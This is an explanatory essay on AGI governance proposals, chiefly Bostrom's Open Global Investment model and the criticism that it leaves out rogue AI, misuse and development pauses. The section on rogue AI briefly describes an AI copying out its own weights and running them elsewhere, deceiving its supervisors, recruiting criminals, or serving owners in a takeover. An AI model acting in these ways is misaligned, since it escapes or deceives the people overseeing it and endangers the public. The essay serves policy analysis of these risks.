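# Whether AGI governance schemes must address rogue AI, misuse and development pauses

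## What an AGI governance scheme settles, and the three matters in dispute

An AGI governance scheme is a proposal for who should own, control and regulate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. The proposals range from a secret project under a single government to a company whose shares almost anyone in the world could buy. Some cover ownership in detail but include little about what should happen if an AI escapes its makers' control, if someone uses an AI to cause harm, or if governments want development to stop. Critics consider these gaps a serious defect, and defenders reply that such matters belong elsewhere. Much of the disagreement depends on a few terms that people use loosely.

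### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers use different thresholds for AGI, so a system could meet one and not another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI in its glossary as a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) require rough parity with people on the vast majority of intellectual tasks, and their practical test is whether the system could do any remote worker's job. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

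It is hard to say whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who date AGI to the first large language models and others who think today's systems still fall short. A governance rule that takes effect "once AGI exists" is therefore useless unless it includes a test for AGI.

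Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. How well a system performs and how many things it can do are separate, and superintelligence requires a very high degree of both. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but it is not superintelligent because it can do little else.

The United States government now uses "superintelligence" differently. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Researchers and campaigners who propose to ban superintelligence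 mean something far narrower, since a ban in the order's sense would outlaw even the software that recommends films.

### Who is building it

A small number of companies do most of the leading work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The main reason is cost. A developer needs specialised staff and very large amounts of data and advanced chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The data centres cost far more. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, and according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance are investing tens of billions a year. Few firms can raise such sums, and most of those that also have the engineers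 and chips are in these two countries.

Governments could in principle pay for such work themselves. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier project. Every scheme therefore starts from private ownership and in effect recommends keeping, reshaping or replacing it.

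### Ownership rules and operating rules

A complete AGI governance scheme consists of ownership rules and operating rules. Ownership rules determine who owns the AGI project, votes on its direction and receives the profit. Operating rules determine what the project may build, what tests a system must pass, and when the developer may release it.

A nuclear power station shows the difference between ownership and safety regulation. Its shareholders own it, elect its directors and bear its profits and losses. A safety regulator decides whether the reactor may start, sends inspectors and can order it to close. The regulator can tighten the limits on the reactor's temperature without changing anyone's stake in the plant, and those limits stay in place even if all the shares are sold.

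The halves do affect each other. Shareholders choose the directors, who choose the managers, and the managers decide every day how far to go beyond the legal minimum. For example, they decide whether to shut down the reactor over one doubtful reading before any inspector asks. Cautious owners may well get a safer plant, but only for as long as they remain cautious, which is one reason countries with nuclear power do not leave safety to the owners.

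Some places already have operating rules for AI. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control over an AI among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. This duty applies regardless of who owns the developer. Such rules come mostly from the host government (the government of the country where an AGI company is based), although other countries can regulate what people sell or use on their own territory.

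Bostrom makes the same distinction. His paper sketches a structure of ownership and control, which he calls "only half of the governance picture". The other half, he says, is the rules that governments impose on the industry.

### The projects that lent their names

Three twentieth-century projects have given their names to the best-known alternatives, and what each name mostly conveys is a form of ownership.

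The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Bostrom notes that it had little outside supervision, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it after President Roosevelt died. Under a "Manhattan Project for AGI", one national government would control development, own the project and write its rules.

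CERN is a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. It built and operates the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator. A "CERN for AGI" would be a similar joint public project, either limited to allies or open to all countries.

Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of governments that set out to build a worldwide communications satellite network. Member countries were shareholders. Their votes depended largely on how much they had invested and how heavily they used the system, although each country had one vote on one of the two governing boards. An "Intelsat for AGI" would likewise make governments investors who expect a return.

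Bostrom's own proposal, Open Global Investment, opens shareholding to private investors around the world as well. A reader who knew only these four labels could guess who would hold the votes in each project, but not what tests an AI would have to pass before release or who would act if it failed one.

### Rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and outside their control. For example, suppose a company trains an AI to run its internal computer network. The AI copies itself to a rented server in another country and keeps working there, although the company had forbidden this and cannot switch the copy off.

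*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides the escape into two stages, exfiltration and adaptation. In exfiltration, the system copies out its own weights, the numbers that training has produced and that define the model. In adaptation, it gets those weights running in an unfamiliar place, which may mean renting computers and passing a cloud company's identity checks. Containment is the attempt to prevent this by isolating an AI so that it cannot act on outside computers or copy itself to them.

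An AI must meet both parts of the definition to count as rogue. An AI that gives its supervisors answers it has the information to know are false is already acting against its developers' intentions, and researchers would call it misaligned, but it has not gone rogue while the developers can still retrain it or shut it down. Equally, one escaped copy on one server is far from a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits loss of control scenarios to those in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Barnett and Scher set a higher threshold, using the term only when humanity loses its power to influence the future, not when it loses control of a particular system. A rule against rogue AI has to apply well before that point, since afterwards there may be nobody able to enforce it.

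A stolen model needs separate treatment from rogue AI, which has no human in charge of it. If a thief copies an AI's weights and sets it to work, the AI is outside its developers' control and is doing things they never wanted, but a person is directing it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect escaped AI, leaves out systems that human attackers direct, and the same boundary is sensible here.

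### Misuse

Misuse is harm that people deliberately use an AI system to cause, whether they are users, owners or governments. For example, an AI might obey a criminal who asks it to break into a hospital's computers and disable them.

The remedies for misuse differ from those for rogue AI, and the two can conflict. Making an AI follow instructions more faithfully can help stop it from going rogue, but it also makes the AI more useful to the criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though the conflict is avoidable in principle. Still, a scheme whose only safety provision was that the AI must do what its developers want would leave the hospital exposed to anyone who owned, ran or stole the system.

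Misuse here means deliberate harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They classify this as a mistake, separately from misuse, because nobody intended harm. Barnett and Scher define misuse more broadly, including incautious people who cause a catastrophe by accident. The narrower definition is more useful for judging governance schemes, because engineers can reduce accidents through testing, whereas a determined adversary will look for a way around the tests.

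Some incidents combine the two dangers. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out. In such cases, they would apply the precautions against both dangers.

A takeover ordered by the owners of an AGI developer is harder to classify. Suppose the controlling shareholders order their perfectly obedient AI to take over the country by breaking into military networks, blackmailing officials and flooding the public with propaganda. To outsiders this looks much like rogue AI, since a powerful system is overrunning the lawful government and they cannot stop it. But the AI is working as designed, so this is not misalignment. It is not misuse either as Shah and colleagues define it, because they limit misuse to harm against the developer's wishes, and here the developer's own leaders are behind the plot. Barnett and Scher would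 probably classify the result as authoritarian lock-in, which they list separately from misuse.

Harm that an AI's owners order it to do still counts as misuse. People chose the harm and the AI carried it out, so the safeguards have to constrain people by limiting who can give the AI orders, recording those orders, and giving others the power to refuse them. An ownership scheme also decides who will command the AI, so a definition of misuse that exempted owners would exempt the people the scheme empowers. Bostrom observes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and could therefore lend itself to coups. People attempting a coup have usually needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials who do such work, some of whom refuse.

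### Pauses and halts

Rogue AI and misuse are dangers, while a pause is a measure that people might take against them or for other reasons. It is therefore odd to list all three as things a scheme has left out.

A pause is a temporary stop or slowing of AI development, with or without stated conditions for resuming. For example, a company might stop training a new model halfway through because its safety team asks for six weeks to test the safeguards, even though no AI has disobeyed and nobody has committed a crime. Switching off one misbehaving chatbot would not count as a pause if work on its successor continued as before.

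Bostrom writes that it could be important for the leading developer to be able to pause or slow down at some critical level of capability while its staff install and test further safeguards. But he notes that a company with rivals close behind may lose the race if it waits.

A halt is a larger undertaking, with no fixed end date, that lasts until development is judged safe. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, want governments to jointly enforce a worldwide halt on dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. A public statement of October 2025 was narrower. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life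 Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, later counted almost 65,000 signatures. People often call such proposals pauses too, but a worldwide prohibition needs different authorities to order it and different means of enforcement than a six-week delay at one firm.

### The question

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, records the complaint that Bostrom's model does not deal with rogue AI or misuse and does not build toward a pause. The comparison with a power station suggests why people might disagree about how serious this is. Nobody faults an electricity company's share register for omitting the rules on reactor temperature, but those rules exist elsewhere and an agency with inspectors enforces them. AI has far fewer enforced rules. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that measures to manage AI's risks were still largely voluntary, with only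 a few governments starting to turn them into law. A scheme that settles ownership and leaves the rest to regulators therefore relies on rules that mostly have not been written yet. The question is whether such a scheme is inadequate if it has few explicit provisions on rogue AI, misuse and pauses, meaning written rules about who must do what when the danger arises.

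## How the Open Global Investment model works

Under Open Global Investment (OGI), companies would develop AGI, people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the model as a working paper in July 2025 and revised it that August. Most rival proposals call for a new institution, but Bostrom writes in a preface to the revised version that OGI is "basically the status quo", or more precisely a model that today's arrangements partly match. He wants companies and governments to move closer to it, and he thinks it also gives people a reason to resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation. He holds this view without great conviction and offers the model mainly so that people can compare it with the alternatives.

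### The five elements

In OGI, one or more corporations develop AGI under five conditions, which Bostrom lists in his abstract:

- (a) Investors from many countries hold shares in the corporations.
- (b) Companies and governments reduce the risk of expropriation, which is the seizure of a company or its profits by a state.
- (c) The corporations strengthen their internal governance.
- (d) They operate within a framework for responsible AI development that a government defines, in a partnership with the government, or both.
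- (e) Countries add international agreements and other measures "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible".

Most of the paper's detail concerns (a) and (b). Safety rules belong mainly under (d), which leaves their content to the government. Element (e) has no minimum, so a world with no international agreement on AI could still satisfy it if none proved feasible.

### AGI Corp

Bostrom imagines an American company called AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. It could be an ordinary corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public mission as well as to profit. Individuals around the world buy its shares, and so do sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Ideally, charities and other non-profit organisations with a mission to benefit all of humanity also acquire a significant portion. The board might meet more often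 than that of a typical large company and have its own resources for internal oversight.

AGI Corp may issue several classes of shares, all of which give their owners part of the profit but which carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustrative figures are 1 vote for a class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Suppose the company issues 1,000 shares with equal claims on the profit:

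| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

The owners of ten shares would control the company, so it matters a great deal who may buy class C. Bostrom suggests that anyone in the world might buy class A, while only citizens of countries that agree to a responsible AI framework could buy the other two classes. Founders and other key parties might also receive class C shares. The United States could use access to class C in negotiations, for instance to persuade other countries to restrict exports of AI chips. The framework requirement is one of the few ownership rules that reward a commitment to safety. A country that refused to join would lose most of its potential influence, although its citizens could still profit.

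Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals of the United States to invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any single country, counting the government and its citizens together. He does not specify whether the limit applies to shares or votes, but it would have to apply to votes to stop one country from dominating AGI Corp. In the example above, a country with all ten class C shares could win every vote while holding far less than 20% of the shares. A country with 200 class A shares would reach the limit for shares with only 1.7% of the votes.

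Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, recently became a real example of such a company. In November 2026 it completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its five classes of stock. The public can buy only class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. A single class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% but no claim on the profit. Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, elect a majority of the board.

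Bostrom would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely. Anthropic's offering let many more people share in the profits but gave them little say over the company.

Other developers are moving towards public ownership. When Bostrom wrote, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already traded on the stock market, while OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were private. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which was due to list its shares in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). OpenAI is still private and has delayed its expected listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

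### One company or several

AGI Corp illustrates OGI-1, the version with one leading company. Governments that cooperate with the company help it get far ahead. They might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive competition law so that it can buy those competitors. The United States could go further by requiring a licence for AGI projects and granting only one. In OGI-N, several companies compete without these favours, which is closer to the present situation.

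Bostrom takes no position on which version is better. If AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it carries a risk of misaligned superintelligence, there is a case for one coordinated project, partly because a company with a comfortable lead can slow down more easily. Competition also weakens the effect of one company's restraint, because if it refuses to build a product it considers harmful, a rival may build it and take the profit.

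The favours in OGI-1 include "regulatory waivers", but Bostrom does not specify which regulations could be waived. Waiving planning rules for a new data centre would do little to weaken AI safety, but waiving pre-release testing would remove the protection that the host government is supposed to provide under the model. A government that relies on one company for its technological lead may be tempted to waive testing too.

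### The three motives

Bostrom gives three reasons for the design. First, it relies on property and corporate law, which courts have long applied and which may prove more robust than an institution invented for AGI. Second, he wants to spread ownership and control widely, including among powerful people and foreign states. Third, the model is feasible because companies could adopt it quickly, without waiting for a treaty or a large public budget, and their current leaders and investors would have less reason to oppose it than to oppose nationalisation.

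Wide ownership is supposed to discourage expropriation, because politicians and rich investors who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose it. It would also let rival countries take part in the leading project, so they might feel less need to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom writes that the prospect of owning shares is currently "certainly not enough" to make rivals of the United States abandon their own AGI projects, though it might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects. Countries might stop racing altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

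Bostrom also argues that OGI would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for global wealth at about 0.89 and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. For an American national project, he generously assumes that all Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, would have equal stakes. Everyone else would have nothing, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96.

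The Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the Lorenz curve. The curve lines people up from poorest to richest and shows how much of the total each bottom fraction of the population owns. In the national project, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so B is 0.021 and G is about 0.96. Ownership of a national project would therefore be more unequal than ownership of a company whose shares were spread like the world's other shares.

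The comparison works for profits but less well for control. Bostrom applies it to both "financial gains and influence", although influence depends on votes, and the share classes in his model separate votes from profits. If seven founders held 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the remaining votes were as unequally distributed as global share ownership, the area under the Lorenz curve would fall by about half. The Gini coefficient for votes would then be between 0.95 and 0.96, practically the same as in the national project. OGI has a clear advantage in the distribution of influence only if the companies also spread their votes, which the founders of successful companies often prefer not to do.

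### What the host government keeps and gives up

The host government retains wide powers over an AGI company. According to Bostrom, it can:

- block the company from developing, deploying or selling particular products;
- set safety standards and establish procedures for monitoring compliance;
- shut down the development of more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards;
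- insist on vetting technical staff and on other measures against espionage.

In a fully realised OGI model, the same government would give up some of its present options, for example by promising never to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. Ordinary taxes would continue and could rise. In a comment under the revised paper, Bostrom wrote that an extra 10% marginal tax on incomes above $1 trillion would be compatible with OGI, but that rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation.

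A government can exercise considerable control over a company without owning it. Lockheed Martin and Boeing, for example, have private shareholders, but the United States is the main buyer of their weapons. It places inspectors in their facilities, limits what they may share with foreigners, and can compel them to give its orders priority. An AGI company could work under similar supervision. One difficulty for OGI is that a federal committee can block foreigners from buying a controlling interest in an American company, and sometimes even a large minority stake, if it sees a threat to national security. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries that have strained relations with the United States, or are under US sanctions, may need special waivers.

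Legal powers are also of limited use if AI improves faster than officials can write rules, so Bostrom thinks effective oversight may require an unusually close connection between company and government. The company could meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, perhaps including the president when the stakes are high. The government could place representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. At the extreme, the two could form a partnership. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field must use their judgement because nobody can direct a battle by issuing regulations. Much would therefore depend on the competence and values of the people in charge at the time, and the ownership rules do little to guarantee either.

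Foreign governments would have weaker powers. They could vote their shares, regulate AI products on their own territory and put diplomatic pressure on the host. If the company were a public benefit corporation, they could also sue it in American courts for neglecting its mission. No single foreign government could use these powers to stop the company from training a dangerous model in the United States.

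### Protections for investors

An AGI company would be a tempting target for its host government. Bostrom points out that it might earn enormous profits and become central to national security while employing few people, and that the public might blame it for mass unemployment. Defence companies have partly protected themselves by spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would have fewer jobs to spread, so Bostrom proposes other protections.

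The simplest safeguard is a pledge by the leaders of the host country and other countries to respect the company's property and independence, made when the company starts and repeated periodically. Pledges are quick to make, but the next leader can ignore them. Bostrom therefore prefers to put the commitments into laws and treaties. AI companies could also use legal devices that oil and mining firms use under unstable governments, such as holding some of their intellectual property through overseas companies.

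The revised paper adds an appendix on whether property law or a treaty better protects a foreign partner. Bostrom argues that the United States has sometimes abandoned its international agreements. In 1943 and 1944 it agreed in writing to continue full cooperation with Britain on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology. Under American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. Shareholders in American companies are better protected, because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and this applies to foreign shareholders too.

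Property rights look safer than treaties in ordinary times, but they offer the least protection to the investors Bostrom most wants to reassure. The appendix mentions American laws that have allowed the government to freeze or seize foreign-owned assets during national security crises, though often with court review or later compensation. A contest over AGI could easily become such a crisis, and compensation in dollars would not restore a rival country's lost influence over the technology.

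Physical measures could help where legal protections fail. AGI Corp could place many of its data centres in other countries, as far as security permits, and keep copies of its model weights abroad. A government that seized the company's domestic property would get only part of what it wanted. If the United States broke the agreement, other countries could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their own soil.

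As one protection, Bostrom suggests giving several countries shared control over whether data centres in the United States can run. Each country would receive a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing messages that nobody else can forge. The data centres would keep running only while enough of these countries periodically sent them signed messages.

Suppose nine countries each hold one key, and the data centres need at least four messages in every period to keep running. If five countries withhold their messages, four still arrive, so six countries must act together to stop the data centres. This matches the two-thirds majority in Bostrom's own example. In general, with M keys and a minimum of N messages, it takes M − N + 1 countries to stop the data centres. With nine keys, a minimum of nine messages would allow any one country to stop them, while a minimum of one would require all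 nine to agree.

The same numbers mean that any four countries can keep the data centres running against the wishes of the other five. The choice of N therefore determines whether it is easier to stop the company or to keep it going. Bostrom intends the switch to protect contractual rights by letting countries halt the data centres until they are satisfied that the United States is respecting those rights. But countries could also use it because they feared that a model was dangerous. He does not explain how the switch would withstand a host government that controlled the buildings and had time to replace the equipment.

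### What the paper contains on safety

In a short section of the paper's first version, "The other half of the picture", Bostrom turns from ownership to regulation. He expects governments, above all the host government, to handle most of the problems AGI will bring. His examples are protecting consumers, maintaining political integrity, helping displaced workers and preventing abuse. Ideally, states would agree on basic global safeguards and add their own more specific rules. He writes that the details of regulation are "not unique to the OGI model and lie outside this paper's scope".

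The companies could also decline to sell products that would harm their shareholders' long-term interests or conflict with their mission. A public benefit charter would give them more freedom to sacrifice profit for the public good, although the boards of ordinary American companies already have considerable latitude to do so. Bostrom's proposal would allow companies to show this restraint but would not require it.

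Bostrom's introduction mentions the risk that misaligned or misused AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and the risk of extreme concentrations of power. His model gives the host government broad authority, including the power to stop development, but has few explicit provisions about when and how to use it. He doesn't specify a test that an AI system must pass before release, an agency to run one, a procedure for dealing with a system that has escaped, or what should trigger a halt to development.

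The August revision, version 1.11, leaves this largely unchanged. Bostrom renamed the section on regulation "The regulatory context of operation" but kept its text. Besides the appendix on property rights, he added notes on sovereign wealth funds for AI and on the "golden share", which gives its holder a veto or the right to make certain kinds of decisions. A government with a golden share in AGI Corp could use it to block an unsafe release from inside the company. Bostrom regards this as a form of soft nationalisation, which he thinks would fit OGI less well than fully commercial ownership.

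Bostrom intends OGI primarily for the period "between where we are now and the emergence of full-fledged superintelligence". After that, he thinks, governance may need fundamental changes, which should be easier to identify by then, perhaps with help from superintelligent AI advisers. He hopes OGI would get the world to that point with less conflict and more widely shared profits and influence. But he does not specify who would decide that the period had ended, or how the companies would hand over control. The most dangerous moment could also come before the handover, since a company could train the first superintelligence while OGI was still in force.

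## The charge of incompleteness and the reply that every scheme shares it

Readers raised the charge of incompleteness with Bostrom in comments under the revised paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. His replies were short and informal, but they are his main answers to the charge.

### The exchange under the paper

One commenter could not see what Bostrom was proposing. Half a dozen large companies in America and China were already trying to build superhuman intelligence, the commenter wrote, and OGI seemed to mean letting them do as they liked. The commenter found nothing in it about a company using its AGI to try to take over the world, or an AGI trying to do so on its own initiative.

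Bostrom answered that governments would regulate the companies or partner with them instead of running an AGI project themselves. He conceded that OGI "doesn't particularly address" an AGI that acts on its own initiative, but called this "a concern common to all of the governance models". He added that the company and the host government could each refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system. The host government could also guard against a takeover by the company by watching it closely, and under the rival models a government laboratory might attempt a takeover too.

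A member of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work, thought Bostrom was wrong about the other models, because the team's own plan, an international halt, addresses the risk that a superintelligence might try to take over by stopping anyone from building one. Another commenter thought Bostrom had understated the case for OGI, because a single leading company with no close rivals could slow down for safety. OGI-1 would then do something about loss of control even without a rule on it.

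Another commenter wanted frontier AI development shut down and wrote that "the only safe AGI is no AGI". Bostrom agreed that for someone with this view OGI "would presumably not be the way to go". He had offered OGI as an alternative to other ways of developing AGI, and the paper takes no position on whether anyone should develop AGI at all. He also thinks AI is more likely to be aligned than to be shut down.

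In a separate exchange, a commenter suggested that governments restrict harmful ways of making money from AI, such as products that manipulate their users. Bostrom replied that such restrictions were "fully consistent with the OGI model", since AGI companies would be regulated like other companies, and probably much more heavily.

In October 2025 Algon summarised the debate for AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, and sorted the criticisms of OGI into three groups: it won't work, it won't do enough, and it will have bad side effects. The second group includes the complaints about rogue AI, misuse and pauses, as well as the complaint that OGI hardly changes the status quo. According to Algon, Bostrom replies that OGI can be extended to handle most of these matters and that pausing AI fits better in a different proposal.

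This short version is fair, but it blurs two points. The commenter to whom Bostrom recommended another proposal wanted AGI stopped altogether, not just paused, and Bostrom's paper says that a leading developer's ability to pause could be important. On rogue AI, he mainly argued that rival models have the same problem. That defence is independent of the claim that OGI can be extended to solve it.

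### The argument in premises

The critics' argument can be set out as follows:

1. Rogue AI and misuse could cause a catastrophe.
2. An adequate governance scheme must handle dangers that could cause a catastrophe.
3. OGI does not handle rogue AI or misuse.
4. Therefore OGI is not an adequate governance scheme.

Bostrom accepts the first premise in his introduction. The argument does not cover pauses unless a critic adds that handling rogue AI or misuse may require pausing development, which many people on both sides believe.

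The conclusion follows only if "handle" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. There are at least three things it could mean.

On the strictest reading, a scheme must contain the rules against a danger to handle it, including who must do what when an AI escapes or a criminal gets hold of one. Premise 3 is then true, and Bostrom more or less says so. Premise 2 is harder to defend. It is reasonable to demand such rules from a complete plan for governing AGI, but Bostrom describes his structure of ownership and control as half of one. A critic who uses this reading can show that OGI would be inadequate if a government adopted it and did nothing else, but Bostrom would agree with that.

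On a looser reading, a scheme handles a danger if it leaves room for rules against that danger. Bostrom needs this reading, and it makes premise 3 false. The host government in OGI can set safety standards, block a release and shut down development, and the ownership rules don't forbid this. But almost any scheme would pass the same test. Passing shows that OGI is compatible with safety, but gives no reason to expect that anyone will write the rules in time.

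The remaining reading is that a scheme handles a danger if it does not obstruct the people trying to deal with it. A scheme can fail even this demand, which might sound like the weakest of all, by allowing a measure on paper while obstructing it in practice. Suppose a power company's articles of association allow the safety regulator to close its reactor at any time, and the company then sells shares to half the cabinet. The regulator still has the same legal powers, but a closure is now much less likely.

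The opponents of AGI need this last reading. Showing that OGI contains no plan for a halt does little for their case, because Bostrom never offered one. Their case is much stronger if OGI would make a halt harder to achieve. One commenter asked whether OGI would help or harm, compared with other models, if alignment proved intractable and the world needed a long pause, and assumed that it would harm.

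OGI might obstruct a halt to development. A long halt could destroy the value of OGI shares as thoroughly as a seizure would, so the powerful shareholders whom Bostrom counts on to resist expropriation would have the same reason to resist a halt. But shareholders also want to stay alive, and a government that had pledged not to seize a company could still regulate it. OGI-1 might also make a halt simpler, since there would be fewer projects to stop. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger, but Bostrom cannot answer the obstruction charge by saying that the scheme merely leaves halts unaddressed.

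### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

Bostrom's remark that the rogue-AI concern is common to all the models is true if it means that every project that builds AGI risks losing control of it. It could also mean that every rival scheme likewise fails to address that risk, but confirming this would require checking each scheme.

The most detailed rival is an Intelsat for AGI, which the philosopher Will MacAskill drafted in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but he wanted something concrete enough to criticise. The note ends with a draft treaty in plain English.

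The project would aim to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. It would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The members would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and stop training frontier models outside the project.

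Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, although only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members (two-thirds). These major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to put on the values it is trained to follow. MacAskill does not list starting or stopping a training run among them, so the United States could apparently make that decision alone, although it may be the most important one for safety.

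The requirement that five other founders agree could be all that stops the United States from making major decisions alone. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% of equity that is for sale, and the votes attached to it lapsed, the American 52% would carry 67.5% of the remaining votes, just over two-thirds. MacAskill includes the requirement in his summary of the proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

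Countries that stayed outside would also face rules. A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train very large models without permission and had not attacked members, by hacking or otherwise. It would receive a share of the profits, access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. OGI has a milder version of this idea, in which only countries that accept a responsible AI framework can hold high-vote shares.

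The treaty text explicitly addresses rogue AI and misuse. It defines a "safe" model as one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control, and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, for example with new biological weapons. A "secure" model is one that nobody could steal, even with a state's hacking resources, or realistically make unsafe. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

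MacAskill's text has explicit provisions that OGI lacks, but they are quite thin. It contains no test for loss of control and no procedure for an AI that has escaped. It requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules linking the safeguards a developer must have to the capabilities of its models, but it leaves the members to agree on the policy later. Bostrom does something similar when he leaves safety standards to the host government, but MacAskill's members would have signed a treaty that obliges them to have such a policy, while an OGI host government could decide against having one.

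MacAskill's proposal also includes some capacity to slow down. One of his main aims is a temporary monopoly on AGI, because it would give the developer room to slow down, and he would highly value being able to stop for even a few months. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, though the switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, much like the cryptographic switch in OGI. To get its lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for more control over development, but to someone who doubts that members would ever use that control, the project would seem only to speed up AGI.

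### CERN and Manhattan models

The other two rivals fit Bostrom's reply better. Bostrom's objections to a CERN for AGI concern speed, cost and secrecy. He asks how a laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries would prevent the theft of models before they were safe. He also points out that the laboratory would not remove competing companies or national projects unless the countries involved made a binding agreement to give them up. The same is true of a bare Intelsat model. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite system, Intersputnik, while Intelsat was operating.

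Joint public ownership of a laboratory does not determine what its staff should do if a model starts deceiving them, or when and how quickly they should pursue AGI. Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific project similar to CERN as one way development might resume after a worldwide halt. The same institution could therefore run an early dash for AGI or a slow, cautious programme decades later, depending on its rules.

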